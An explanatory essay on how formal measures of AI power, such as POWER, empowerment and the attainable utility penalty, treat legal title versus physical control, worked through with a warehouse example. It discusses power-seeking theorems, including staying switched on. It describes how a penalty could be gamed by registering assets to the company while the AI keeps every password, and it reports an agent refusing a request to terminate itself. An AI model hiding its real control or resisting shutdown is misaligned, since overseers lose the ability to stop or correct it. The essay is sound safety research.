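# Physical control and legal ownership in formal measures of an AI's power

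## An asset the AI runs and a company owns

Formal measures of an AI's power are numbers that express how wide a range of outcomes the AI could bring about, and how reliably. They come from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and they borrow most of their mathematics from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them. The measures do not separately account for who owns the things the AI uses, although AI systems increasingly operate shops, accounts and equipment that legally belong to somebody else.

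Suppose a logistics company asks an AI to build and run a warehouse. The AI picks the site, hires the contractors, orders the racking and automated forklifts, and sets up the software that opens the doors and moves the stock. When the building is finished, the company's lawyers register the deed in the company's name. The AI keeps the access credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys for the doors, the forklifts and the ordering system. It can still fill the building, empty it or lock everyone out, just as it could before the registration. Did registering the deed reduce the AI's power?

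Most people could be persuaded of either answer. The company can now sell the building, borrow against it, or ask a court to evict its occupants, and the AI can do none of this in its own name. But the AI can still open every door, and perhaps nobody else can.

A shop in San Francisco already operates under something close to this arrangement. The startup Andon Labs, which studies how autonomous AI systems behave in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the shop and had an AI agent called Luna run it. According to Blooloop, a news site for the visitor-attractions trade, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and had a corporate card, a phone, email and access to the cameras. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* describes the two founders as free to sit back and observe. Luna hired two full-time workers, but their formal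 employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). By mid-August 2026 Luna had also dismissed a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and first had to be reminded of it. Andon Labs therefore holds the lease and the employment contracts, while Luna makes most of the decisions. The warehouse is a simpler case because the company owns the building outright.

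### States, actions and values

Whether the AI's power fell depends partly on what "power" means, which formal work defines fairly exactly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are harder to pursue. The paper quantifies power using a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent (here the AI) that acts repeatedly in a changing world.

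A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment. For the warehouse, it might list which shelves are full, where the forklifts stand, which credentials the doors accept and whose name is in the land register. An action is anything the agent can do from a given state, such as sending the command to open a dock door, ordering stock, or doing nothing. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for each action in each state. When the AI sends the dock door command, the door might open 99 times in 100 and jam once. If the company has cancelled the AI's credentials, the same command leaves the door shut.

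In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on earlier history. Legal title depends largely on history, such as who bought the land, from whom, and whether the sale was valid. That history can affect the model only if the modeller includes it in the present state and the transition function gives different probabilities because of it.

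A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and so represents a goal. One reward function might give 1 point for each day the warehouse holds parcels, another for each day it holds computer servers, and a third for each day it stands empty. Reward shapes what an AI learns to do in training, but a power measure can use reward functions as a set of test goals, none of which the AI needs to be pursuing.

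The discount rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With a discount rate of 0.9 and one step per day, a point tomorrow counts as 0.9 of a point today, and a point the day after as 0.81. (Economists use the same term the other way round, so that a high rate means impatience. Here a rate close to 1 means that the distant future counts almost as much as the present.)

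Optimal value combines all of these. It is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from a given state if it follows the best policy for that reward function. Suppose the goal is to have servers in the warehouse, and the AI needs one day to move them in, after which they stay for good. With a discount rate of 0.9, the optimal value is 9 points. If the credentials no longer work and the AI has no other way in, the value is 0. If there is an even chance that the company permanently cancels the credentials before the AI can start, the value is 4.5.

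This sum doesn't depend on whether the AI plans to install servers, and the AI may go on shipping parcels for years. Optimal value is what the AI could achieve if it tried and made no mistakes, so it is a generous estimate for real systems. Turner and colleagues do not extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones, leaving that to later work. Their measure, POWER, averages such values over many reward functions, and other measures count reachable outcomes in other ways.

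### Title, physical control, contract and enforcement

The principal is the person or organisation the AI acts for, in this case the logistics company. Title is the legally recognised claim to own an asset, and is often recorded in a register. It usually includes several rights, such as the right to occupy a building, to let it and to sell it. An owner can part with some of these rights and keep others, as Andon Labs' landlord did when it let the shop.

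Physical control is the ability to use, change or withhold an asset, regardless of legal rights. It can come from keys, passwords, machinery, or the skill to run a system that nobody else understands. The word "physical" is a little loose, since an AI controls a warehouse mostly through software, but the effects are physical.

English land law has long dealt with cases in which one person holds title to land and another controls it. In *Powell v McFarlane* (1977) the court presumed that the owner with the paper title is in possession unless there is evidence to the contrary. A person without that title must show factual possession, which the judgment describes as "an appropriate degree of physical control", and an intention to possess. The House of Lords returned to both elements in *J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd v Graham* (2002), a dispute over land that a company owned on paper and the Graham family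 occupied. Under that decision, the person must intend to exercise control on their own behalf and for their own benefit.

This second element would keep most AI systems from counting as possessors, even if courts treated them as persons capable of possession. Like a night watchman, an AI that faithfully runs a warehouse for a company has the control but lacks the intention. A measure built only on reachable states doesn't test for intention, so the squatter and the watchman get the same score if they can do the same things. This is crude, but there is a reason for it in AI safety, where researchers find a system's intentions hard to verify.

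Lumen Learning's *What is a Contract?* gives a short definition of a contract, "a legally enforceable promise", and a fuller American one that refers to a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy. The company might agree in a contract with its insurer to store only dry goods in the warehouse. If the AI fills the warehouse with lithium batteries, the insurer may refuse to pay after a fire. A promise can give the company or the AI a reason not to do something, but it doesn't make them physically unable to do it.

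Enforcement is what owners, courts, police, banks and registries do to bring the use of an asset into line with its legal ownership. For example, a technician cancels a password, a bank declines a card, a registry refuses to record a sale, or a court orders an occupier out. Some of these steps prevent a use, while others only impose consequences afterward. If nobody takes any of them, one party can hold title to an asset for years while another physically controls it.

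Other fields make the same distinction. Economists distinguish economic rights, which are what a person can actually do with an asset, from legal rights, which are what the state recognises. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues separate institutional powers, which belong to the social and legal framework that agents work within, from operational powers, which are agents' practical abilities. They add that institutional powers can enable operational ones when other people accept the commitments involved. For example, a bank clerk who honours a signature turns a legal right into a practical ability. For simplicity, the paper's measures cover only operational powers.

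### Why researchers measure an AI's power

Much of the interest in these measures comes from a worry that capable AI systems will acquire more power than anyone intended. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, including many in which someone can shut the agent down or destroy it, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a wide range of options open. The warehouse AI, for example, can neither ship parcels nor install servers when switched off, so staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, as does keeping its credentials. The theorem is about optimal policies in a mathematical model, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale.

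A designer who can measure an AI's power can subtract that measure, or changes in it, from the AI's reward. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner explained one such method, attainable utility preservation. The designer starts with a partial goal, such as crossing a room or making widgets, that doesn't mention breaking things or interfering with others. The method then subtracts a penalty for how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Turner's first experiments used randomly generated reward functions as those other goals.

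The method is still in use. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of it in a design for AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. The design has five separate objectives, including deference to humans, truthfulness and low impact, and weights them so that obedience and limits on impact outrank the task.

Evaluators and regulators can also use such measures. The benchmark in *SafeMCP* (2026) tests AI agents that use software tools. Its grader looks for a prohibited action and the earlier power-seeking step that made it possible, then penalises the action but only flags the step. Attainable utility preservation is stricter in this respect, since it penalises a change in ability even if the AI never uses that ability. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators directly observe and limit an AI system's agency,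 which is a related property.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose a designer applies a penalty of this kind to the AI that builds the warehouse. At the start, the AI can do little with the empty field. At the end, it can use the working building for dozens of purposes, and the measure records a large gain. If all of that gain counts as the AI's own power, the penalty grows with the quality of the work, because better doors, forklifts and software let whoever runs them do more. The AI then scores best by building a poor warehouse, or none. The problem could be worse under Nayebi's weighting, because the low-impact objective takes priority over the task and a more valuable warehouse would not offset the penalty.

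*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post about tracking whether people are losing control to AI, raises a similar problem with statistics on AI use. The post argues that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, people have not necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many will be glad of the help.

Excluding every asset whose title is in the principal's name would repair the penalty only by introducing the opposite error. The AI could build ten warehouses, a fleet of lorries and a data centre, register them all to the company, keep every password, and show no gain in power. This could happen without any scheming by the AI, because training that rewards a low score will favour whatever lowers the score most easily, and registering an asset to the company is much easier than giving up control of it.

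The first error is likely to be noticed sooner, because a company that asked for a warehouse will notice if it has an empty field. A company that has the deed but no working control may notice nothing for as long as the AI does its job, because the parcels go out either way. The difference appears only when the company wants the AI to stop. Ordinary use of these systems gives little evidence of whether the company could stop them. When Andon Labs let *Fortune* staff try an agent called Vendo, one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Lichtenberg reported that it refused. The staff member was a customer rather than Vendo's principal, so the refusal may have been proper, and it doesn't show whether Andon Labs could have taken control back.

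Both versions of the penalty also measure only what the AI can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes attainable utility preservation for working from the agent's perspective and not measuring what humans can do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead measures people's ability to attain a wide range of goals. But the question about the deed would not be simple even if the penalty measured what the company can do. The post on disempowerment describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, and points out that this person has not gained much power. The logistics company could be in the same position if the AI gave it the deed and every password but nobody on its staff knew how to run the building.

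## What the power measures take as input

A power measure is a mathematical function, so its result changes only if its inputs change. None of the measures described here takes ownership as an input, so registering the warehouse in the company's name can affect the result only indirectly, by changing another input. The measures differ in their inputs, and so in how a deed might affect them.

### POWER

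Turner and colleagues start from a Markov decision process without a reward function, which leaves the states, the actions and the transition function. To calculate POWER, a modeller adds a discount rate, γ, and a probability distribution over reward functions, which sets how much each possible goal counts in the average. The formula for a state s is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

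Here V(s) is the optimal value from s when R is the goal, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total of future rewards into a weighted average. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, the future steps have weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9, and the factor is 1/9. With a rate of 0.99, the weights add up to 99 and the factor is 1/99. If rewards run from 0 to 1, POWER also lies between 0 and 1, and a higher discount rate doesn't inflate it.

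In the paper's simplest examples, each reward function gives every state its own random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. Suppose the AI has permanently lost all access to an empty warehouse. Every later state is the same as the present one, so the AI receives that state's number at every step, and the weighted average equals that number. Over many reward functions, it averages 1/2, so any dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

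Now suppose the AI can either leave the warehouse empty for good or fill it with parcels for good. For each reward function, the best policy chooses the state with the higher number. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER of the state in which the AI makes this choice is 2/3. (The larger number is below x only if both are, which has probability x squared, and that distribution has a mean of 2/3.) By the same reasoning, three lasting options give 3/4 and nine give 9/10, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

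An option adds less to POWER if it doesn't last. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can stay in its present state but can visit a second state only on alternate steps. The warehouse would be like this if the AI could fill it one day but staff always emptied it the next. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

If the state includes the owner's name in the land register, that name affects the result of the formula only if it changes what the AI can do next or if some of the reward functions assign value to it. The optimal value is the value of the best policy, even if that policy breaks a contract or the law.

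This model has only one agent. The company's staff, its bank and the courts are all part of the transition function, as are the weather and the forklifts. POWER therefore doesn't show whether the AI's gain was somebody else's loss. If the AI gains the use of a building, its POWER can be the same whether the company has been shut out or is willingly sharing the building. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

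POWER also depends heavily on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being switched off, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare a distribution with its rearrangements, in which the states swap rewards. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as a state with fewer under at least half of these rearrangements, but not necessarily all.

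The philosopher David Thorstad criticises theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Most of his objections concern whether the theorems predict catastrophic behaviour by real AI systems, not whether POWER is a good measure. One of the two that do affect the measure is that power in this sense means only a better expected position for reaching one's goals. An agent can therefore score highly without having power over anybody, and an agent that values shutdown most would be seeking power by shutting itself down.

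The other point comes from Thorstad's Dreamland thought experiment, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, entering it is favoured under the theorem. With nine such states, any of which the agent can stay in, its POWER is 9/10, compared with 2/3 for the warehouse with two lasting uses, even though the agent in Dreamland has no influence on anything outside it.

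A defender could reply that the sheep states are much alike and should receive similar rewards. This seems right, but then somebody has to decide before the calculation which differences between states matter. The same decision arises with legal title. If each possible name in the land register makes a separate state with its own random reward, an AI that can change the name gains POWER even if the change affects nothing else.

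### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from research on artificial life and predates most work on AI safety. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* in 2005 as a single quantity that could stand in for several specific ones, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status or the money in a person's bank account. More of any of these gives the organism more options.

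The measure treats the agent's actions as messages, which travel through the world and arrive at the agent's own sensors some steps later. In information theory, the mutual information between two signals is the number of bits that the received signal gives, on average, about the one sent. This number depends on how often the sender uses each message. The channel capacity is the highest value that any pattern of use can achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor readings:

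empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between the actions and the later sensor reading

Suppose the AI can open or shut each of two dock doors, and both doors always respond to its commands. There are four possible results, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If one door's motor burns out, commands to that door have no effect, which leaves two possible results, or 1 bit. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that in a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

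The first example is a maze in which the agent can step in four directions or stay put. On an open floor, the 25 possible sequences of two actions lead to only 13 different squares. Different routes to the same square count once, so two-step empowerment is about 3.7 bits.

Unreliable actions carry less information. If a door stays shut unless the AI sends a command to open it, and the command always works, the capacity is 1 bit. If the command fails one time in ten, the capacity is about 0.76 bits. If it fails half the time, whether because of a bad motor or because a guard keeps overriding it, the capacity falls to about 0.32 bits.

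A modeller calculating empowerment needs to choose a sensor and a number of steps, and needs the probability of each sensor reading after each sequence of actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that the calculation uses no information about goals. The modeller therefore avoids POWER's problem of choosing a distribution over reward functions, but an agent can score highly by influencing things that matter to no goal. A thousand warehouse lights that the AI can switch separately would give it 1,000 bits, compared with 2 bits for the doors.

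The choice of sensor partly determines what a measure counts. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as the same action if the sensor detects only which page is open, but as different actions if it also detects hand movements. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the state count. If a sensor for the warehouse covered the contents of the shelves but not the land register, any ability to alter the register would add nothing to the measured power. If the sensor also covered the register, the measure would include the AI's ability to change the entry, but that is still different from treating the AI or the company as the owner.

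Salge and colleagues open their introduction by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Their formula gives a good reason to have one available, but it doesn't take ownership as an input. A borrowed or stolen corkscrew gives the same number of bits as one's own, provided nobody takes it back within the number of steps considered.

Salge and colleagues note that the empowerment calculation assumes an agent free to choose any action, whatever it usually does. An AI that would never touch the company's stock without permission therefore scores the same as one that would, if both have the same access. Other people's behaviour does affect the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure the empowerment of a human who shares an environment with a robot, and they average over the robot's likely actions to obtain the probabilities in the human's channel. If an AI's empowerment is measured the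 same way, the likely actions of the company's guards and technicians help determine the probabilities in the AI's channel.

### Relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty

POWER and empowerment each score a single state. Relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty compare two situations, because they are meant to discourage an AI from causing side effects while it pursues a task.

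Researchers at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. The calculation needs the transition function, the present state and a baseline state, such as the one that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. Every state in the model gets a reachability score from each of these two starting points. The score is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if getting there takes time, and 0 if it is impossible. The penalty is the average loss:

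relative reachability penalty = the average, over all states x, of [reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from the present state], counting negative differences as 0

Suppose the model has four states, in which the warehouse is empty, full of parcels, full of servers or reduced to rubble. For simplicity, this example ignores the time it takes to move between states. From a working building, the AI can reach all four. If it demolishes the building, it can no longer reach three of them, so the penalty is 0.75. The penalty would be the same if the building belonged to a neighbour and the AI had been able to use it in the same ways. If the AI gained access to ten more warehouses without making any state unreachable, the penalty would be 0, because gains do not count. Relative reachability therefore measures lost options, and on its own it would not detect an AI that was accumulating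 assets.

The attainable utility penalty, which is the one used in attainable utility preservation, counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue other, auxiliary goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of spilled paint, which makes it harder to achieve any goal that needs a clean factory floor. Turner hopes that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, which the designers may have failed to specify. In its basic form, the penalty for an action is:

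penalty = the sum, over auxiliary goals, of the absolute difference between [attainable utility after the action] and [attainable utility after doing nothing]

The agent multiplies this by a constant that sets how cautious it is, then subtracts the result from its task reward. Later versions of the penalty change some of these details.

Suppose the warehouse is finished and empty, and an engineer who is on site only today offers to connect its doors and forklifts to the AI's software. Three auxiliary goals give one point for each day the building holds parcels, holds servers or stands empty, respectively, and the discount rate is 0.9. If the AI does nothing, it can never move anything in, so its attainable utility is 0 for parcels, 0 for servers and 10 for emptiness. If it accepts, it can move things in tomorrow and have them in place the day after, so parcels and servers are worth 8.1 points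 each. Emptiness is still worth 10. The penalty for accepting is 8.1 + 8.1 + 0 = 16.2 points.

If the engineer is also available tomorrow, the penalty is much smaller. "Doing nothing" lasts for one step, after which the formula assumes that the AI pursues each auxiliary goal as well as it can. Waiting would delay the AI by only a day, so parcels and servers would still be worth 7.29 points each, and the penalty would be 1.62. The penalty is therefore small for taking access now that the AI could easily obtain later. None of these figures depends on whether the company, the AI or a stranger owns the building.

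### Gains for the user

This example resembles an objection a reader raised with Turner in an online discussion of the penalty. If an AI invents a much better solar cell, its owner becomes richer and more powerful, partly at other people's expense. The penalty appeared to forbid this, and the reader worried that people would then prefer AIs without it.

Turner answered that the idealised penalty does not directly penalise gains in the user's power, and that whether it discourages them indirectly depends on the idealisations. The penalty is traded off against progress on the task, so a plan that gives the AI some power can still be the best one if it makes enough progress. Turner agreed that penalties of this kind make an AI considerably less competitive, and that this creates pressure to cut corners.

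The reply works fairly well for the solar cell. The AI can hand over the design, and the company can build factories the AI has no access to. Most of the company's gain is separate from whatever the AI has gained by learning about solar cells.

Turner's reply is less helpful when the user owns an asset and the AI runs it. In the warehouse, the same doors and forklifts give both the company and the AI their gains. The company can now store parcels because the AI can, so the AI's attainable utility for the parcel goal also rises. Turner's reply means that the company's gain adds nothing to the penalty. It doesn't settle whether the AI's use of the company's building should count as a gain for the AI, though under the basic formula it does count.

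Attainable utility, like optimal value, doesn't depend on what the AI plans to do, so it is the same even if the company's AI would use the building only as instructed. To exempt the company's assets, the penalty would need information about which assets those are and whether the company could stop the AI from using them for something else.

### Resources that nobody owns

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) come closer to the subject of property because they model resources as a separate item. They aim to show formally why agents with very different goals would acquire resources, and they don't offer a numerical measure of power.

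The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. A resource transition function then gives the set of resources from that region "now available to the agent". These can be energy, raw materials, machines or techniques. The agent chooses the strategy that leads to the highest total utility across the regions at the end.

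A resource is available to the agent whether the agent owns it, has borrowed it, has stolen it or operates it for somebody else. The warehouse is therefore in the AI's pool as long as the AI can use it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that resources are never a disadvantage, since they can only add to the agent's freedom of action. This is reasonable for physical control but less so for legal title, because the owner of a building may owe property tax and may be liable if the roof falls on somebody. If the company holds the deed, it takes on these burdens while the AI can still use the warehouse.

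The main theorem concerns a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. If the agent can collect resources there without using up what it puts in, and those resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the agent cares somewhat about the region, the result still holds when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will trade and cooperate only while doing so brings it more than taking the resources by force or other means.

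For example, suppose the AI wants a neighbour's steel, which is worth 10 points to its goal. If it buys the steel, it loses 6 points, for a net gain of 4. If it takes the steel, it loses 3 points through effort and expected retaliation, for a net gain of 7, so it takes the steel. If better locks and a nearby police station raise the loss from taking it to 8 points, the net gain is only 2, and the AI buys. The neighbour has the same title to the steel in both cases, so title has no effect of its own in this model. The AI respects it only if enforcement makes taking the worse option or if its utility function gives weight to the neighbour's interests.

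In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power more generally, without regions or step-by-step rewards. The agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives every final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

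Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways. In the simplest, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some additional ones. A stricter version requires the range to extend further in every direction, so that the agent can do better no matter what it wants. The other two apply the same tests after relabelling the outcomes, so that control over one outcome can count as much as control over another. Tarsney gives money, energy and computing power as examples of things that might extend an agent's range in every direction, but does not formally define a resource and describes this connection as "a bit more tenuous" than the others. Tarsney also includes no test of whether the money belongs to the agent.

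These definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could reliably show which of two situations an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof's example fits the warehouse quite well. Suppose the building has three possible uses. One party can veto any one of them, after which the other two are equally likely. The other party has no veto but can raise the probability of any one use to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Someone who would be happy with all but one use should prefer the veto, which rules out the bad one. Someone who wants one particular use should prefer the second position, which gives a 3/5 chance of it instead of 1/2.

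An owner with a deed may have something like the veto, and an AI with the credentials something like the second position. Which of them has more power then depends on what they want. POWER can rank them only because the modeller has already chosen a distribution over goals. If each use has an independent random value between 0 and 1, the veto is worth 0.625 on average and the second position 0.6, but a different distribution could reverse the order.

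Tarsney also describes a group of friends ordering a pizza together. They all like the same toppings, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order, because each could bring about any result with certainty, but only because of how the others would respond.

Much of a deed's practical value comes from how other people respond to it. A locksmith may change the locks for the person named in the deed, and a bank may lend that person money. If the decision tree includes these responses, registering the warehouse in the company's name can widen the range of lotteries open to the company and narrow the range open to the AI. If the locksmith never comes and the AI's software still controls the doors, the AI has the same range of lotteries as before.

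## When a change of title changes measured power

The case of the locksmith who never comes is one instance of a general result, which has a short proof. If nothing in the physical world responds to the name in the land register, and the measures' goals or sensors cover only physical facts, then changing the name does not change the value of any of these measures. A change of title can therefore change measured power only if something physical responds to the name, or if the goals or sensors cover more than physical facts.

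### Why the name alone makes no difference

Split the state of the warehouse into two parts. The physical part, x, covers the stock, the doors, the passwords that the doors accept and the whereabouts of the guards. The other part, o, is the name in the register, which is either the company's or the AI's. (If the law doesn't let an AI own land, the second name could be that of a shell company the AI runs.)

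Assume that the probabilities of the next physical facts depend only on the present physical facts and the AI's action, not on the titles recorded in the register. Assume also that every test goal rewards only physical facts.

Now take any one of these goals and suppose that the AI has a limited number of days. With no days left, the value is 0 under both names. With one day left, the AI receives the reward for x, which is the same under both. With two days left, it receives that reward plus the discounted value of its best action. Each action leads to the same physical facts with the same probabilities under both names, and the values of those facts with one day left are already equal. So the values with two days left are equal too, and the same step works for three days, four days and so on. As the number of days grows, these values settle on the optimal value for an endless future:

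V(x, o) = R(x) + γ × the maximum, over actions a, of [the sum, over next physical facts x′, of P(x′ | x, a) × V(x′)]

The name o does not appear on the right-hand side, so it cannot affect the left.

The argument also applies to policies that are not optimal. Any policy that depends only on physical facts does equally well under either name. A policy that depends on the register, such as "ship parcels only if the company is the owner", may behave differently under the two names, but it can never do better than the best policy that depends only on physical facts.

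POWER is an average of optimal values minus present rewards, so it is the same whichever name is on the deed. The attainable utility penalty for signing the deed over to the company is 0, because every auxiliary goal is as attainable afterwards as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Empowerment is also the same if the sensor detects only physical facts, because the name then doesn't affect the probabilities in the channel.

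Computer scientists have a more general way of finding details that make no difference. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes a relation called bisimulation, which groups states that behave alike. Two states belong in the same group if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group. To find the groups, an algorithm starts with all the states in one group and keeps splitting any group whose members differ in these ways. In the warehouse model, it would separate a full building from an empty one (if the goal treats them differently), but it would never separate a full building owned by the company from a full building owned by the AI.

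Bisimulation also handles a case that the short proof excludes. Suppose a clerk reads the register every morning and does nothing about it. The clerk's knowledge is a physical fact, so the name in the register now affects the next physical facts. But the states before and after the clerk reads the name still behave alike, so they fall into the same group.

However, even a small difference can break exact bisimulation. If one guard in a thousand checks the register before letting a lorry in, the company's building and the AI's building no longer behave exactly alike. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states, which is small when rewards and probabilities are nearly the same. They prove that this distance limits how far the optimal values can differ. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao,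 Xu and You, 2025) extends the idea to two separate processes, which here could be the same warehouse under its two registrations.

Their bound implies that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two warehouses differs by at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest amount by which the name can change the probability of any physical outcome in one step. With γ at 0.9 and δ at 0.001, POWER differs by at most 0.01. With γ at 0.99, the limit rises to 0.1 because a small daily effect has longer to accumulate. The negative result therefore still holds approximately if people act on the register very rarely.

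### Four uses of the warehouse

Suppose the finished warehouse can hold parcels, servers, frozen food or furniture, and the use the AI chooses tomorrow will be permanent. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, as before, POWER is 4/5. If a sensor shows what is in the building, the four possible results can be told apart, so empowerment is 2 bits. Both figures are the same whether the company or the AI is the registered owner.

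The result changes if the goals also cover the register and the AI can edit it. The AI can then bring about any of eight states, such as "servers, company" or "servers, AI", each with its own random reward. POWER rises to 8/9, and empowerment rises to 3 bits if the sensor also reads the register. The present owner's name still has no effect, because the AI can reach the same eight states whichever owner is listed at the start. The increase comes entirely from the ability to edit the register. If a clerk let the AI enter any of a hundred names, POWER would be 400/401, although the AI could do nothing new with the building.

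If the goals cover the register but the AI can't edit it, POWER goes back to 4/5 under both names. The four reachable states depend on the name, so an individual goal may be easier to achieve under one name than the other. But all eight rewards come from the same distribution, so the best of any four has the same average. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that swapping the states and the rewards together leaves such averages unchanged.

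A distribution that favours one name can give a stranger result. Suppose the designers want the company to own the building, so they add 0.1 to the reward in every state where it does. The best of the four uses is then worth 0.9 on average under the company's name and 0.8 under the AI's. If the AI can't edit the register, a transfer to the company raises the AI's POWER because its test goals become easier to satisfy, even though the AI can't do anything new.

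One-way transfers cause a different problem, because a designer might mistake the loss of a choice about title for a loss of power over the warehouse. Suppose the deed is in the AI's name, and the AI can sign it over to the company but can never get it back. Before signing, the AI can reach all eight states. After signing, it can reach only four, so POWER falls from 8/9 to 4/5 and empowerment from 3 bits to 2. Relative reachability would give a penalty of 0.5, because half of the states are now out of reach. The AI can still put the building to all four uses, and it has lost only the choice of whose name is in the register. To measure control of the building, it would be better to leave the register out of the goals and the sensor, and keep it in the state only so that other people can respond to it.

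### When somebody blocks the use

Title can affect what the AI does with the building if it changes what other people do. Suppose the AI has to start on one of the four uses tomorrow. With probability q, somebody stops it. For example, a technician cancels its credentials or a bailiff changes the locks. The AI is then shut out for good and enters the same eviction state whichever use it tried. With probability 1 − q, the attempt succeeds and nobody interferes later.

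The chance of being stopped is the same for all four uses, so the best policy for each goal is still to try the use with the highest reward. That use is worth 0.8 on average. The eviction state has its own random reward, which averages 0.5. Therefore:

POWER = (1 − q) × 0.8 + q × 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.3q

To calculate empowerment, suppose the AI uses each of its four actions equally often. If the attempt succeeds, the sensor shows which action the AI took, giving 2 bits of information. If somebody blocks it, the sensor shows only the eviction and gives no information about the action. The average is 2(1 − q) bits. No other mix of actions gives more, because four actions can carry at most 2 bits and blocked attempts carry none. Information theorists call this setup an erasure channel.

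| Blocking probability q | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

POWER seems to fall much less than empowerment because a dead end has a POWER of 0.5 rather than 0. If we subtract 0.5 from POWER, both measures fall in the same proportion. The 0.5 depends on treating eviction like any other state. If every goal gave eviction a reward of 0, POWER would be 0.8(1 − q) and would also fall to 0.

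To measure the effect of the title, a modeller needs two values of q, one for each registration, so no single figure in the table shows it. Suppose somebody would stop the AI 1 time in 10 if the deed were in the AI's name and 7 times in 10 if it were in the company's. Registering the building to the company instead of the AI then lowers POWER from 0.77 to 0.59 and empowerment from 1.8 bits to 0.6. In general, POWER falls by 0.3 times the difference between the two values of q, and empowerment falls by 2 bits times that difference.

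If nobody would enforce the company's title, the two probabilities are equal and the transfer has no effect. They can also be equal when both are high. Suppose the warehouse stands on a military base where the guards stop nine attempts in ten, whoever owns the building. The guards reduce the AI's POWER to only 0.53, and transferring the title doesn't change it.

The difference can even be negative. Police might investigate a warehouse registered to an unknown shell company but leave alone one registered to a respectable logistics firm. If registration in the logistics firm's name cut the blocking probability from 0.3 to 0.05, the AI's POWER would rise from 0.71 to 0.785.

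### Slow, temporary and predictable enforcement

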